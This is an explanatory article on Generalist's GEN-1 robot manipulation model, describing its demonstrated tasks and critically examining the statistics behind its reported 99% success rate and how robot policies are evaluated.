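# GEN-1: Generalist's robot foundation model and its 99% task success

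## What is GEN-1, and what did Generalist announce?

GEN-1 is an AI model that controls robot arms in real time. It turns camera images and other sensor readings into movements for jobs that people usually do by hand, such as folding cardboard boxes or packing phones into cases. The American company Generalist announced it on 2 April 2026 in a blog post, *GEN-1: Scaling Embodied Foundation Models to Mastery*. The post reports an average success rate of 99% on tasks where Generalist's previous model, GEN-0, reached 64%. It also reports that GEN-1 finishes tasks roughly three times faster than the earlier state of the art, and that each result required only about one hour of recordings made on a robot.

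A 99% success rate at folding a box is an achievement because robots running GEN-1 work in less predictable conditions than factory robots, which have been fast and reliable for decades.

### Why folding a box is hard for a robot

Most industrial arms repeat movements that an engineer programmed, which works because the factory brings every part to the same place in the same position. Generalist attributes the record of industrial robots since the early 1960s to precision and tight control over the robot's surroundings. But someone has to arrange those surroundings, and an expert has to program the arm. Generalist's later post, *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, puts the programming at months of effort.

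This method is poorly suited to a flattened cardboard box on a table, because the box lies at a slightly different angle every time, its creases may be stiff or worn, and a flap can spring back once the gripper lets go. Until the gripper touches the cardboard, only the arm's position matters. After that, the result also depends on force and friction, which are hard to see on camera. One task in Generalist's *Research Preview*, a set of videos from 2025, was to fold a box, coil a bicycle-lock chain into it and close it. Closing it meant lining up flaps on both sides at once, to within millimetres, with an arm strong enough to crush the box.

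Engineers can write a separate control program for each stage of a job like this. Boston Dynamics used that approach to make Spot, its four-legged robot, open doors. Andrew Barry, one of Generalist's founders, worked on that behaviour. In a podcast interview, Automated's *Andrew Barry on Why Dexterity Is the Next Breakthrough in Physical AI* (2026), Barry describes each stage as a hard-coded controller covering its own range of situations. Barry is still proud of the result, but says the newer learned models handle a far wider range, including situations absent from their training.

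Those models are neural networks that learn a task from examples. The trained network that runs on the robot is called a policy, and it turns sensor readings into movements. In the simplest version, the network imitates recorded demonstrations, and small errors build up. If a gripper lands slightly off the crease, it leaves the flap at an angle that no demonstration contained, so the policy's next movement is likely to be further off, and the one after that further still. Suppose, for illustration, that a policy sends 100 commands a second and that an error of a tenth of a millimetre grows by 1% with each command. The error is still under 0.3 millimetres after one second, but it reaches about 2 millimetres after three seconds, which may be enough to miss a flap, and more than 14 millimetres after five.

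Researchers have known about this "compounding error" since 1988, according to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025). In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that it can be severe even when disturbances die out by themselves and the demonstrator acts smoothly and predictably. On some such tasks, every smooth, deterministic imitator makes an error when it runs that is exponentially larger, in the number of steps, than the error achievable on the demonstrations. The demonstrations show what the expert does, but they may not reveal how the system would react to other actions. Two different systems can fit the same recordings and need different corrections, and a policy that copies the expert closely will destabilise one of them. By contrast, the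 errors of models that output words grow at most polynomially with length.

This is a worst-case theorem, so it does not predict how well a given policy will handle cardboard. It also has exceptions. In simulations, Simchowitz and colleagues found that policies that commit to a short sequence of actions at a time accumulated less error. They also proved that plain imitation can work if the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of situations, which is a reason to care about the variety of a robot's training data as well as the amount.

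### How a learned policy folds the box

Generalist's starting setup was roughly two robot arms at a table. Each arm has an end effector (the gripper, hand or tool at its tip), in this case a plain two-finger gripper. Cameras record the flat box and the grippers. The policy receives those images and readings such as joint positions, and outputs the next movements. In the 2025 preview, Generalist gave the rate as 100 actions a second. In the GEN-1 announcement, it wrote only "real-time", but at the same rate a 12-second fold would take about 1,200 actions.

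The policy uses closed-loop control, which means it keeps correcting its movements from fresh sensor readings. If a flap springs back, the next images show it standing up, and the policy can press it down again. An arm replaying a fixed recording would go on to the next fold regardless. Barry told Automated that people work similarly. They aren't especially accurate on any single grasp, but they try again when they miss, so they nearly always finish the job. A policy that can do this doesn't have to be exact at every step, which makes compounding error much less of a problem.

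The network learns in two stages. The first, pretraining, is general and happens before the model encounters the task it will do. Generalist pretrained GEN-1 on more than half a million hours of recordings of people doing various activities with data hands, the company's devices that turn a person's hands into robot-like pincers and record their view and movements. In both *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* and its later work on GEN-1.5, Generalist tracked this kind of learning by next-action prediction error, which measures how far the network's predicted next movement is from the recorded one. For our box, pretraining should teach the network something general about how thin materials bend and how a grip slips, but it teaches nothing about these particular arms.

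In post-training, Generalist trains the pretrained model further for one task on one robot, using about an hour of data recorded on a robot. Fine-tuning on demonstrations is one form of post-training. Generalist also lists reinforcement learning, in which a model improves from the results of its own attempts, and "multimodal human guidance", which it doesn't explain. Because the pretraining data contain no robots, the model has to learn the folding sequence and the robot body it is using at the same time.

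Robot data often come from teleoperation, where a person controls the robot remotely while the system records the task. The recordings match the robot exactly, but every hour of recording requires a working robot, power, and space. Barry gives this as a reason for sending devices out to people instead.

To see what pretraining contributes, Generalist also trains the same network on the task data alone. This is the from-scratch baseline, and in the GEN-1 announcement it is a version of GEN-0 without pretraining. Confusingly, Generalist also says that it trained GEN-1 itself "from scratch", although GEN-1 had an enormous amount of pretraining. There the phrase means that the company started with almost nothing from anyone else's network and used its own recordings.

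An intervention is when a person corrects, resets or restarts the robot during a run, for example if a box slides off the table while the robot is folding boxes. Generalist's long videos show runs without interventions. The company uses "improvisation" to mean recovering from an unexpected situation with a movement that wasn't in the task's demonstrations. For example, if every demonstration pressed a flap down with the left gripper, a policy that used the right gripper when the left was stuck would be improvising.

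A model built in this way is an embodied foundation model, a large neural network trained on broad data about physical activity and then adapted to control robots on many tasks. Physical Intelligence, a competing company, compares the idea to a person who learns a new skill quickly by drawing on a lifetime of experience. One approach is a vision-language-action model, or VLA, which adds movement outputs to a model pretrained on images and text, so it starts with some knowledge of what a cardboard box is. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's current VLA in November 2026. Another approach is a world model, which learns to predict how a scene will change, often as a result of actions, such as where the box's flap will be after a push. The start-up Embo (2026) is building its robot model this way, pretraining it mainly on internet video.

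Generalist declines to call GEN-1 a VLA or a world model. Its *beyond world models* (2026) calls GEN-1 a "native foundation model for physical interaction", although the same post says the company has spent over a year combining ideas from VLAs and world models. The refusal is therefore partly about branding, but GEN-1 does have a different starting point, because roughly 99% of its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, do not come from an earlier model.

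### The company and its models

Pete Florence, Andy Zeng and Andrew Barry founded Generalist in 2024. It has offices in San Mateo, California, and in Somerville, near Boston. Florence and Zeng came from Google DeepMind, and Barry, the chief technology officer, had worked at Boston Dynamics. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Florence helped create PaLM-E, an early AI model for robotics, and RT-2, an early VLA. Generalist has since moved away from VLAs.

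Generalist says its mission is general-purpose robots, starting with dexterity. Barry justified this to Automated on commercial grounds, saying that robots can already move around well but are much less valuable than they could be because they can barely handle anything. Barry had also worked on many robots that were very hard to sell, and the founders decided from the start to use tasks people already pay for as their benchmarks. This helps explain why the demonstrations lean towards packing and folding.

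Generalist showed a research preview in 2025 and followed it in November with GEN-0, which it presented as evidence that robot models improve predictably with more data and computing power. It introduced GEN-1 on 2 April 2026, a date implied by The Robot Report's *Generalist introduces GEN-1 general-purpose model for physical AI* (2026), published a day later. In July the company extended GEN-1 to many end effectors, from five-fingered hands to power screwdrivers, as Generalist's *towards machines with a thousand hands* describes. GEN-1.5 followed in August 2026, with an early ability to learn short, simple tasks from a single demonstration.

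### What Generalist means by "mastery"

Generalist uses the success rate, the speed and the hour of robot data to support its belief that GEN-1 is the first general-purpose AI model to achieve "mastery of simple physical tasks". It defines mastery as the combination of reliability, speed and improvisation.

Reliability here means repeatable performance across different tasks, systems and environments. Speed means how soon the robot finishes the task, so a robot that moves quickly but fumbles its grasp three times is slow. Improvisation, which Generalist thinks robotics has most lacked, is the ability to find another way to the goal when something unexpected happens. The company adds that anyone judging mastery should consider how much data the model needed to reach it.

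These are sensible things to want from a robot, but the definition is a rather loose threshold because it sets no minimum for any of them. The kind of evidence also varies. Generalist gives percentages for reliability and times in seconds for speed, but only descriptions and videos for improvisation, with no count of how often the model recovered or failed. The comparisons differ too, since the 64% is for Generalist's own earlier model, while the speed claim also involves a model from Physical Intelligence.

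Generalist acknowledges that not every task it attempted reached 99%, and that some jobs would need higher success rates or speeds than GEN-1 achieves. It does not say how many tasks fell short, which makes it hard to judge how general the result is. The newsletter *This Week in Robotic Learning (TWIRL) #2* asked whether nearly all of the attempted tasks reached 99%, or closer to half, or a fifth.

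### What Generalist released

Generalist published the blog post and a collection of videos, gave partners early access, and provided an email address for companies that wanted to use the model. Some of the videos run at normal speed, and the long ones play at 50 times normal speed. By late 2026 Generalist was inviting people to join a waitlist for GEN-1.5.

Generalist did not publish a technical paper. It also did not release the model's weights, the trained values of its parameters, so outside researchers cannot run GEN-1 themselves. It did not give the model's size either, though it had compared versions of GEN-0 with 1, 6 and 7 billion parameters. On GEN-1's scale, Generalist said only that the model used more computing power and more data.

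Generalist later reported, in its July post on end effectors, that fine-tuning GEN-1 for a new tool changed its weights by between 2.5% and 11.4%. The post also divided the network into parts for sensor processing, "harmonic reasoning" and actuation. Harmonic reasoning is the company's name for a method that lets the model think and act at the same time. *This Week in Robotic Learning (TWIRL) #2* quotes a one-sentence description of it and regrets that no more detail is available.

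Generalist writes that it is "even more accurate to refer to GEN-1 as a system", because components around the neural network are also critical to its performance while it runs, as they are in commercial chatbots. Between GEN-0 and GEN-1, the company also changed its pretraining, post-training and methods for running the model. The rise from 64% to 99% therefore reflects the differences between two whole systems, and it is impossible to tell from the headline figures alone how much of it came from the larger dataset.

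## Which tasks does GEN-1 perform in the demonstrations?

The announcement shows GEN-1 kitting auto parts, folding T-shirts, servicing robot vacuums, packing blocks, folding boxes and packing phones. In each case, two robot arms repeat the same short job. A new employee could probably learn any of these jobs in an afternoon, but most are very hard to program.

### Kitting auto parts

Kitting means collecting different parts into one box or tray for the next person to use. On a car assembly line, for example, a kit might hold the washers, hoses and belt for one engine, so the worker who fits them doesn't have to walk between shelves. In Forbes' *Generalist Is Betting Its Robot-Training Gloves Will Usher In Robotics’ ChatGPT Moment* (2026), Generalist's chief executive, Pete Florence, named kitting as one of the high-dexterity jobs GEN-1 can bring to off-the-shelf robots.

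Factories still rely on people for much of this work because a kit mixes parts of different shapes, and the mix changes with the product. A conventional robot would need each part to be in a known position, and might need a special gripper for it. Flexible parts are much harder to handle. A steel washer keeps its shape, so a program only needs its position and angle, but a rubber belt can lie in countless shapes and changes shape again as the gripper pulls it. Barry told Automated that flexible objects are hard to model, which makes it hard to write code for them. In the video feature *Inside The $440 Million Startup Building The Brain For Physical AI*, a member of Generalist's team admits having had no idea how to write software for the belts.

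In GEN-1's version, one hand puts a washer on a shelf, then the other hand takes it and puts it into a slot. Viewers on the forum Hacker News noticed the robot turning the washer to fit and bending a belt into a square slot. One asked whether the robot had a map of where the belt should go, but Generalist doesn't describe one. The policy would have learned from demonstrations where the belt ends up, and the cameras show how the belt is currently lying.

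Barry also mentions stuffing a hose into a foam pad, apparently for the same kit. Foam is awkward because it grips the part while giving way, so a push in roughly the right place may not be enough. Generalist's *physical commonsense* shows a video of an earlier GEN-0 model in which the robot has to nudge a washer twice to get it into a tight foam slot.

The robot kept kitting for more than an hour without intervention. This is the only one of the six runs that Generalist measures by time alone, without giving the number of kits completed.

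### Shirts, boxes and phones

The robot folds 86 T-shirts in one run. Cloth is difficult to handle because pulling one corner moves the rest of the shirt, so every fold changes the shape the robot has to work with next. The two hands also have to work together, since a shirt held at only one point hangs in a bunch. Generalist says the model recovers when a large, soft object ends up in a very unexpected configuration.

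Shirt folding is also the most familiar demonstration in the field. Barry told Automated that Generalist did it partly because everyone kept asking. On Hacker News, a Generalist employee acknowledged that many companies had already shown it, but said it was significant that GEN-1 could do it as one of many tasks "and do it with mastery". *This Week in Robotic Learning (TWIRL) #2* compares the run with that of Physical Intelligence's π0.6 model, which folded varied laundry in an unfamiliar home, and rates that ability to handle novelty as probably more impressive. I expect a laundry would want both consistency and the ability to handle novelty, but folding 86 shirts in a row is evidence only of consistency.

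GEN-1 folded more than 200 boxes in a row, which would take at least 40 minutes at its reported time of about 12 seconds per box. Apart from the springy flaps, much of the difficulty is in tucking one piece of card into another, because the gap is narrow and the card buckles if the gripper pushes too hard. One Hacker News viewer remarked on how gently the robot closed the boxes with its second finger. A GEN-0 video shows a similar movement. After a first attempt fails, the robot folds in a cardboard tray with its other finger, then inserts the edge of a flap into the box.

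In the phone task, the robot packed a phone into a case more than 100 times in a row. Generalist had already shown GEN-0 on a similar task at GTC, a conference held by the chipmaker Nvidia. (The GEN-1 announcement dates this to March 2025, but it must mean March 2026, because the model it describes includes improvements made since November 2025.) Generalist's *The Real Breakthrough Behind Our GTC Demo* explains that the parts of the box fit together tightly, so the robot has to move precisely, and that it also has to control its force to avoid crumpling the paper and card. These demands conflict because a tight fit usually needs a firm push, which can ruin thin card.

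### Vacuums and blocks

Servicing a robot vacuum involves removing its pads and turning the machine over. The steps Generalist describes are closer to routine cleaning than to repair. The robot needs enough force to get a pad off, but too much could pull the vacuum out of its other hand. It then uses both hands to spin the vacuum while turning it over, so the hands have to stay coordinated while the object is moving. A speaker from Generalist says in the video feature that nobody would try to do this with traditional programming. GEN-1 serviced vacuums more than 200 times in a row.

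Packing blocks is the simplest task and has by far the longest run, at more than 1,800 in a row. Blocks are rigid, and the robot mostly has to pick them up and put them in the right place. The main difficulty is that a crooked block can leave too little room for the next one. Elite Robots (2026), a robot-arm maker that worked with Generalist on GEN-1, calls this run "block stackings", although Generalist calls it packing. Elite Robots links its arms to this run and to the 200 boxes.

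The run lengths are therefore hard to compare. A run of 1,800 blocks may have fewer chances for something to go wrong than a run of 200 vacuums, and estimating the true failure rate from any of these runs requires statistical analysis.

### What changes between repetitions

Within a run, the workstation, robot, object type and goal stay the same. The object's position and angle can change slightly each time, and so can its shape if it is made of cloth or card. This is far more variation than a programmed arm normally handles, but much less than a person meets in a day of packing.

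Generalist leaves out some details that would help readers judge how much the tasks varied. It doesn't say whether the robot serviced 200 different vacuums or the same few repeatedly, whether the 86 shirts differed in size and fabric, or how the next box reached the table. If a person puts each box down in nearly the same place, the job is easier than taking boxes from an untidy pile. The objects may be realistic, because Barry says Generalist brought partners' tasks, and sometimes their exact parts, into its offices for testing.

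There is better evidence that the surroundings don't matter much. Barry told Automated that tasks transfer between the company's two offices with no additional data. When a visitor asked what would happen if the lights went off, the staff switched them off during the demonstration and saw no difference. At GTC, GEN-0 ran throughout the exhibition's opening hours with no training data from the hall, on a robot that had reached Generalist's office only shortly before.

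Generalist has also demonstrated GEN-1's tasks in public since the launch. At the Automate trade show in Chicago in June 2026, Universal Robots arms folded boxes and Flexiv arms worked on vacuums, according to Mitchell (2026) in *How Generalist uses human demonstration data for robot learning*. A live show is harder to edit than a video, but Mitchell doesn't report how often the robots failed.

### How to read the captions

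"Fully autonomous" means that the neural network controls the robot without a human teleoperating it. Some companies use remote operators, and a skilled one can make a robot look very capable. One Hacker News viewer found GEN-1's movements so natural that they first suspected a hidden operator. The phrase doesn't mean that the robot chose its task or set up its own table.

Clips marked "1x speed" play in real time, while those marked "50x" compress an hour of kitting into 72 seconds and would show a 12-second box fold in about a quarter of a second. At 50x, viewers can see that the robot kept working and can count the objects if they are patient, but they would struggle to spot a fumbled grasp or a slightly crooked flap. The 1x clips show those details for only a few repetitions, so neither kind of video is enough to check the quality of all 200 boxes.

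A run still counts as "without intervention" if the robot fumbles and recovers without help. That seems reasonable to me, since a customer mostly cares about the finished box, but it means the runs can include imperfect attempts.

### From variety to repetition

Generalist's 2025 demonstrations had a different emphasis. In the *Research Preview*, robots packed the bicycle lock, sorted fasteners, returned screws to a jar and took Lego apart.

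In the fastener task, the robot had to pick small, thin pieces out of clutter and place each one in the right compartment, facing the right way. Generalist ran the task in a room and on a model of arm that it had not used to collect data for it. With the screws, the robot could scrape them off a magnetic holder, pick them up one by one, or bend a paper plate into a funnel and pour them into the jar.

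In the Lego task, the robot gripped assembled bricks, wiggled and twisted them apart, and threw each brick into the bin that matched its colour. The bins could be in any order and position, so the robot had to look for the right one. It also couldn't make the task easier by slowing down, because a brick thrown too slowly doesn't reach the bin.

Generalist's *The Robots Build Now, Too* shows a robot copying a small Lego structure that a person has built. The robot has to work out from the camera images which bricks to use and in what order, then press them together with sub-millimetre precision. Generalist tested this only with structures of three two-by-four bricks in four colours. It calculates that these allow 99,840 combinations, since there are 1,560 ways to join three bricks, ignoring colour, and 64 ways to colour each arrangement.

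Generalist evaluated GEN-0 on a similar variety of tasks in November 2025. The 16 sets of tasks included building Lego, packing fast food, and sorting, untangling, buttoning and hanging clothes.

In the Lego demonstrations, the correct result changed with each attempt, whereas GEN-1 has to produce the same result hundreds of times. A single successful copy of a new Lego structure is already interesting, but a single packed phone is much less so, because a company that ships phones needs the hundredth to be packed as well as the first. Generalist published no success rate for the Lego copying.

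The six tasks still differ from one another, though there is little variety within each. *TWIRL #2* considers this breadth GEN-1's most distinctive feature, and knows of no other model with such a range of control on simple, dexterous tasks. In August 2026, Generalist showed GEN-1.5 attempting ten short tasks, such as opening zippers and jars, after a single demonstration of each. It succeeded 59% of the time on average, so Generalist has so far shown its highest reliability and its quickest learning in separate demonstrations.

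### Which kinds of task are missing

None of the six tasks resembles a long household chore such as cleaning a kitchen, which might involve fifty different steps and where an early mistake can cause trouble much later. GEN-1's longest published time for a single repetition is 15.5 seconds, for a phone, although a full kit of car parts presumably takes longer. *TWIRL #2* asks whether Generalist tried more complex tasks and fell far short of 99%, or only just below it, but the company hasn't answered. Generalist later showed GEN-1.5 joining two separately demonstrated tasks, unzipping a pencil pouch and taking money out of it, which is a small step towards longer tasks.

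The demonstrations also don't show robots moving around a building, because Generalist chose to start with dexterity. The team has run its models on wheeled robots, and Barry reports that the models "do not seem to care very much". I find that plausible for the arm movements, but finding a room, remembering where the plates are and getting past a closed door are additional problems. Samantha Castellanos, Generalist's founding mechanical engineer, told Mitchell that the company had not run its models on a humanoid as of August 2026.

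The demonstrations don't include open-ended instructions. Generalist trains GEN-1 separately for each task, so the goal is set before the run begins. Barry says that adding language would make the system very steerable and that the company has done "a little bit of that". But the six tasks don't show whether someone could ask the phone-packing robot to pack the charger first.

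## What does the 99% success rate measure?

The 99% in the headline is an average over three of the six tasks: servicing robot vacuums, folding boxes and packing phones. For each of these, Generalist published success rates for GEN-1, GEN-0 and the from-scratch baseline (GEN-0 without pretraining).

| Task | GEN-1 | GEN-0 | From-scratch baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 99% | 50% | 2% |
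| Folding boxes | 99% | 81% | 13% |
| Packing phones | 99% | 62% | 42% |
| Average | 99% | 64% | 19% |

The averages are simple means of three success rates. GEN-0's rates add up to 193, for an average of 64.3%, and the baseline's add up to 57, for an average of 19%. The kitting, shirt and block tasks have long videos but no published success rates for GEN-1 or any earlier model.

With only three tasks, one can change the average a lot. Without the vacuum task, GEN-0 would average 71.5% and the baseline 27.5%. The order of difficulty also differs between models. The baseline did much better on phones than on boxes, while GEN-0 did worse on phones.

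GEN-0 failed on about one box in five, and GEN-1 fails on about one in a hundred. Generalist writes both that GEN-1 achieves 99% and that it "exceeds" 99% on several tasks, and in its later post on GEN-1.5 it writes "99%+". These small differences in wording matter because a robot that succeeds 99% of the time fails ten times as often as one that succeeds 99.9% of the time.

The GEN-0 in the table is the November 2025 version, not the improved one that packed phones at GTC. Generalist gives no success rate for the improved version, so the phone-packing gap between GEN-1 and its immediate predecessor may be smaller than 37 points.

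### What Generalist left out

Generalist doesn't say how many trials it used to calculate any of these percentages, but we can work out a minimum. If 99% is an ordinary proportion rounded to the nearest percent, GEN-1 attempted each task at least 67 times and failed at least once, because no rate from fewer trials rounds to 99%. For GEN-0's 81% on boxes, the minimum is 16 attempts, 13 of them successful.

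Even with those minimum counts, luck would be a poor explanation for the difference on boxes. GEN-0 would have failed 3 of 16 attempts, and GEN-1 would have failed 1 of 67. If the models were equally good, GEN-0 would have at least three of the four failures about 2% of the time. So GEN-1 is very probably better than GEN-0 at this task, provided that Generalist tested both under the same conditions.

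The 99% itself is less certain. Suppose GEN-1 succeeded in 99 of 100 trials. A 95% confidence interval, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in 95% of repeated experiments, would run from about 94.6% to 99.8%. The robot's true failure rate could therefore be about five times higher or lower than 1%. This calculation uses the Wilson interval. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends either this or the exact Clopper–Pearson interval for rates near 0 or 100%, where the usual textbook approximation is inaccurate.

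Generalist also doesn't define success. For a box, it could mean that every flap is tucked in, that the box is square and undamaged, or just that it looks closed. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a large comparison of robot models, shows how much the definition can matter, because it scored partial progress as well as full success. When a model called MolmoAct2 had to close a laptop, it got the lid at least nearly closed in 24 of 25 trials but closed it completely in only seven. Counting the nearly closed lids as successes would raise the success rate from 28% to 96%.

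People also make mistakes when they apply a clear criterion. For *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), the Toyota Research Institute had a second group of people review about 27% of nearly 2,700 real-robot trials, and their verdicts on success differed from the original ones in 2.31% of cases. Toyota's tasks were often longer and messier than folding a box, so the judges' error rate may be lower for GEN-1. Still, a 2% disagreement between judges hardly matters when a robot succeeds half the time, but it could obscure the true success rate when the robot fails only once in a hundred attempts.

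Generalist also hasn't said how many of its attempted tasks fell short of 99%, and choosing tasks by their scores can inflate the published rates. Suppose a robot's true success rate on a task is 97% and Generalist tests it 100 times. The robot has about a one in five chance of succeeding at least 99 times. A company that tested twenty such tasks this way and published only those with scores of 99% or above would publish about four, all with overstated success rates. There is no evidence that Generalist did this, but a list of all the attempted tasks and their scores would rule it out.

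### What 200 boxes in a row can prove

The long runs supply some of the missing information because they are reported with counts. If a robot fails with probability *f* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of completing *n* attempts without a failure is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *f* at which this chance drops to 5%. This bound is close to 3/*n*, an approximation called the rule of three.

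The table below applies this to the published runs, assuming for now that every attempt in them succeeded. For a robot with a true success rate of exactly 99%, it also gives the chance of completing each run on the first try and the average number of attempts needed to produce such a run.

| Run | Upper bound on failure rate | Chance for a 99% robot | Average attempts needed by a 99% robot |
|---|---|---|---|
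| 86 shirts | 3.4% | 42% | 137 |
| 100 phones | 3.0% | 37% | 173 |
| 200 boxes or 200 vacuums | 1.5% | 13% | 646 |
| 1,800 blocks | 0.17% | 1 in 72 million | About 7 billion |

The shirt, phone, box and vacuum runs are all compatible with a 99% success rate, but none is long enough to establish it. That would take 299 successes in a row, or 473 attempts with only one failure. The block run is long enough, with 1,800 blocks packed in a row. A robot that dropped or misplaced one block in a hundred would essentially never do that, so GEN-1's success rate on blocks must have been well above 99% during the run. This is the best evidence of reliability in the announcement, though it comes from the easiest task.

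The last column, calculated as ((1 − *f*)⁻ⁿ − 1)/*f*, shows why it matters how Generalist picked its runs. On average, a robot that fails once in a hundred boxes would need 646 attempts to produce a perfect run of 200, which would take a little over two hours at 12 seconds per box. A robot with a 98% success rate would need about 2,800 attempts on average, or just over nine hours.

The upper bounds hold if Generalist decided in advance which run to count, but not if it left the robots running for days and published the best stretch. Generalist doesn't say which it did. Choosing a good stretch for a video would be normal, since a demonstration is meant to show what the robot can do.

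The assumption of independence is also doubtful. Two hundred boxes folded in one session share the same arms, camera positions and lighting, and probably the same batch of cardboard. *Physical AI* lists shared setups and continuous operation among the reasons robot trials may be correlated. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a simulated benchmark for industrial robots, has a related problem because each job starts from the state the previous one left. Its remedy is to model the dependence explicitly or, more strictly, to treat the whole run as the statistical unit, which would make 200 boxes folded in one session a single observation.

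A single session can be misleading if failures cluster on particular days. A robot might fold every box correctly on nine days out of ten and fail on a tenth of its boxes on the remaining day, perhaps because the cardboard is damp. Its overall success rate would be 99%, but its chance of folding 200 boxes in a row on a random day would be about 90%, compared with 13% for a robot with the same overall rate whose failures are spread evenly. One perfect session is therefore very weak evidence of how the robot performs on a bad day. Five sessions of 40 boxes, on different days and with different batches, would be a better test than one session of 200.

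### "Without intervention" and "without failure"

The calculations so far assume that every box in the run was good. But a run "without intervention" can include bad ones, because a robot can fold a box badly, push it aside and start the next one without help.

GEN-1 could have completed 200 boxes in a row and still have a 99% success rate if two of the boxes were bad but didn't interrupt the run. In that case, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1.5% to about 3.1%. Alternatively, all 200 boxes may have been fine, and the 99% may come from a separate test. The phrase "folding boxes over 200 times in a row" suggests finished boxes, but Generalist doesn't say that anyone inspected them.

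A robot can work continuously for an hour and still make mistakes. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, describes an uncut hour in which a humanoid from the company Figure sorted packages with a claimed accuracy of 95%, or about one error in every twenty packages. The robot occasionally struggled but recovered without a prolonged failure.

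Other companies tend to drop the distinction when they repeat the results. In its press release, Elite Robots described Generalist's runs as "flawless, zero-intervention performance" and put them next to a figure of 100,000 hours between failures. That figure presumably describes the arm's motors and electronics. At 99% success and 12 seconds per box, GEN-1 would fail about once every 20 minutes of folding.

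### GEN-0 had already reached 99%

When Generalist introduced its earlier model, GEN-0, in November 2025, it already reported "up to 99% peak performance in certain cases". Those cases combined the full pretraining dataset with all the available task-specific data (more than 550 hours). With 1% of that task data (5.6 hours), more pretraining still raised success rates considerably, but the best results required all the task data.

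GEN-1's advance is therefore reaching 99% with about one hour of robot data per task. The 550 hours used for GEN-0 covered more than one task, so this isn't a 550-fold reduction in data per task. If Generalist spread those hours evenly over the 16 sets of tasks in its other GEN-0 experiments, each set had about 34 hours. The GEN-0 claim of "peak performance in certain cases" is also weaker than 99% on each of three named tasks. A reduction of around thirty times would still be large, but Generalist hasn't published the figures needed to calculate it.

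Generalist also described its testing of GEN-0 more fully. It used blind A/B evaluations on real robots, in which the evaluator compares two models without knowing which is which. Evaluators make many small decisions during a trial, such as how carefully to position the box, when to give up on a stuck robot, and whether a slightly crooked flap counts as a success. Someone who knows that the new model is running may unintentionally favour it. Generalist plotted the results with standard errors, which estimate how far an average is likely to differ from the true value by chance.

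The GEN-1 announcement doesn't mention blinding or standard errors, though Generalist may have used the same procedure and left it out of a short post. By August 2026, Generalist was again reporting some uncertainty. It gave GEN-1.5's average after one demonstration as 59%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, but didn't give the number of trials or explain whether the spread was between tasks or between repeated tests.

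### How researchers test robot policies

Generalist's omissions are fairly ordinary for the field. According to the survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), papers on dexterous robots typically report 10 to 20 real trials per condition with no confidence intervals. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, calculates that for a policy that succeeds around 90% of the time, the uncertainty is about 19 points in either direction with 10 trials and about 6 points with 100. It recommends at least 100 trials for claims about a single task. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) also finds that about 100 real trials are needed to keep the uncertainty within ten points in the worst case, when the true success rate is near 50%.

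More careful studies can still report misleading uncertainty when success rates are near 100%. Nguyen and colleagues gave each policy 25 trials per task and published standard errors for all the success rates. One policy, Physical Intelligence's π0.5, put a mug on a coaster in all 25 trials, and its success rate is listed as 100% plus or minus zero. But 25 successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to 11%. The standard error is zero only because its formula uses the observed failure rate, which was zero.

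For a policy as reliable as GEN-1, 100 trials aren't enough to measure further progress. An evaluator needs about 2,300 trials of each policy to have an 80% chance of telling a 99% success rate from a 98% one at the conventional 5% significance threshold. Sequential tests, which let the evaluator stop as soon as the evidence is sufficient, can reduce the number of trials. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* describes one that needs up to 32% fewer trials than earlier procedures.

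The Toyota study avoids the problem by making its tasks harder. Its team aimed for success rates of around 50%, where differences between policies are easiest to see, and ran 50 real trials per task, policy and condition. Evaluators ran the trials without knowing which policy was running. For each starting arrangement of objects, they ran every policy once in random order, restoring the scene each time by matching the camera view to a reference image. This way, a change in lighting during the afternoon would affect all the policies about equally.

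The team considers the relative success rates its most important results, because making a task easier or harder changes the absolute rate. For example, letting the box start at more varied angles would lower the success rate. Comparing GEN-1's 99% with 64% is likewise more informative than the 99% alone, because the difficulty is roughly the same for both. But since GEN-1 already reaches 99% on all three tasks, the same test could show little improvement in a future model.

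Blinding doesn't help if a laboratory's own tasks and rooms happen to suit one policy. Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) tried to solve this in *RoboArena* by spreading the testing across seven academic institutions. Evaluators devised their own tasks and scenes, ran two anonymous policies one after the other, and recorded which did better. To check the method, the team also ran all seven policies on all 612 tasks. The distributed comparisons came closer to this exhaustive ranking than conventional testing, which uses a fixed set of tests at one site, and they needed no more trials.

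RoboColosseum extended the idea in autumn 2026 to 124 sites, including homes, food courts and factories, and to four kinds of robot. It also kept a set of fixed tasks, for which each policy trained on the same 100 demonstrations. After this training, π0.5 averaged 93.6% on five tasks with a two-armed robot. When the evaluators chose the tasks freely and the policies had no task-specific training, no system exceeded 13% in any task category. Nguyen and colleagues also found that the rankings from the free tasks poorly predicted those from the fixed ones, and that they changed considerably from one robot to another.

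GEN-1's 99% counts as a fixed-task result, because Generalist trained the model on each task and probably tested it on similar equipment. RoboColosseum did not include GEN-1. Nguyen and colleagues cite Generalist's work among several "compelling demonstrations", but say the reliability of such models in real deployments remains hard to establish. Two months before GEN-1 appeared, Rivière and Denain advised readers not to assume that a robot can handle new objects or places unless someone has tested that ability.

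Some evaluators are abandoning success rates. According to Robotics and Automation News (2026), PhAIL, a benchmark from Positronic Robotics, measures units per hour and mean time between failures on a picking task, and publishes a recording of every run. These measures suit continuous work better because they penalise a robot that eventually succeeds but takes a minute to recover from each mistake.

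### What a convincing test of GEN-1 would report

In a good test, Generalist would write down the tasks, what counts as a good box, the number of runs, and their starting times before the first trial. It would then report every run, including failed ones, and the tasks on which GEN-1 fell short of 99%.

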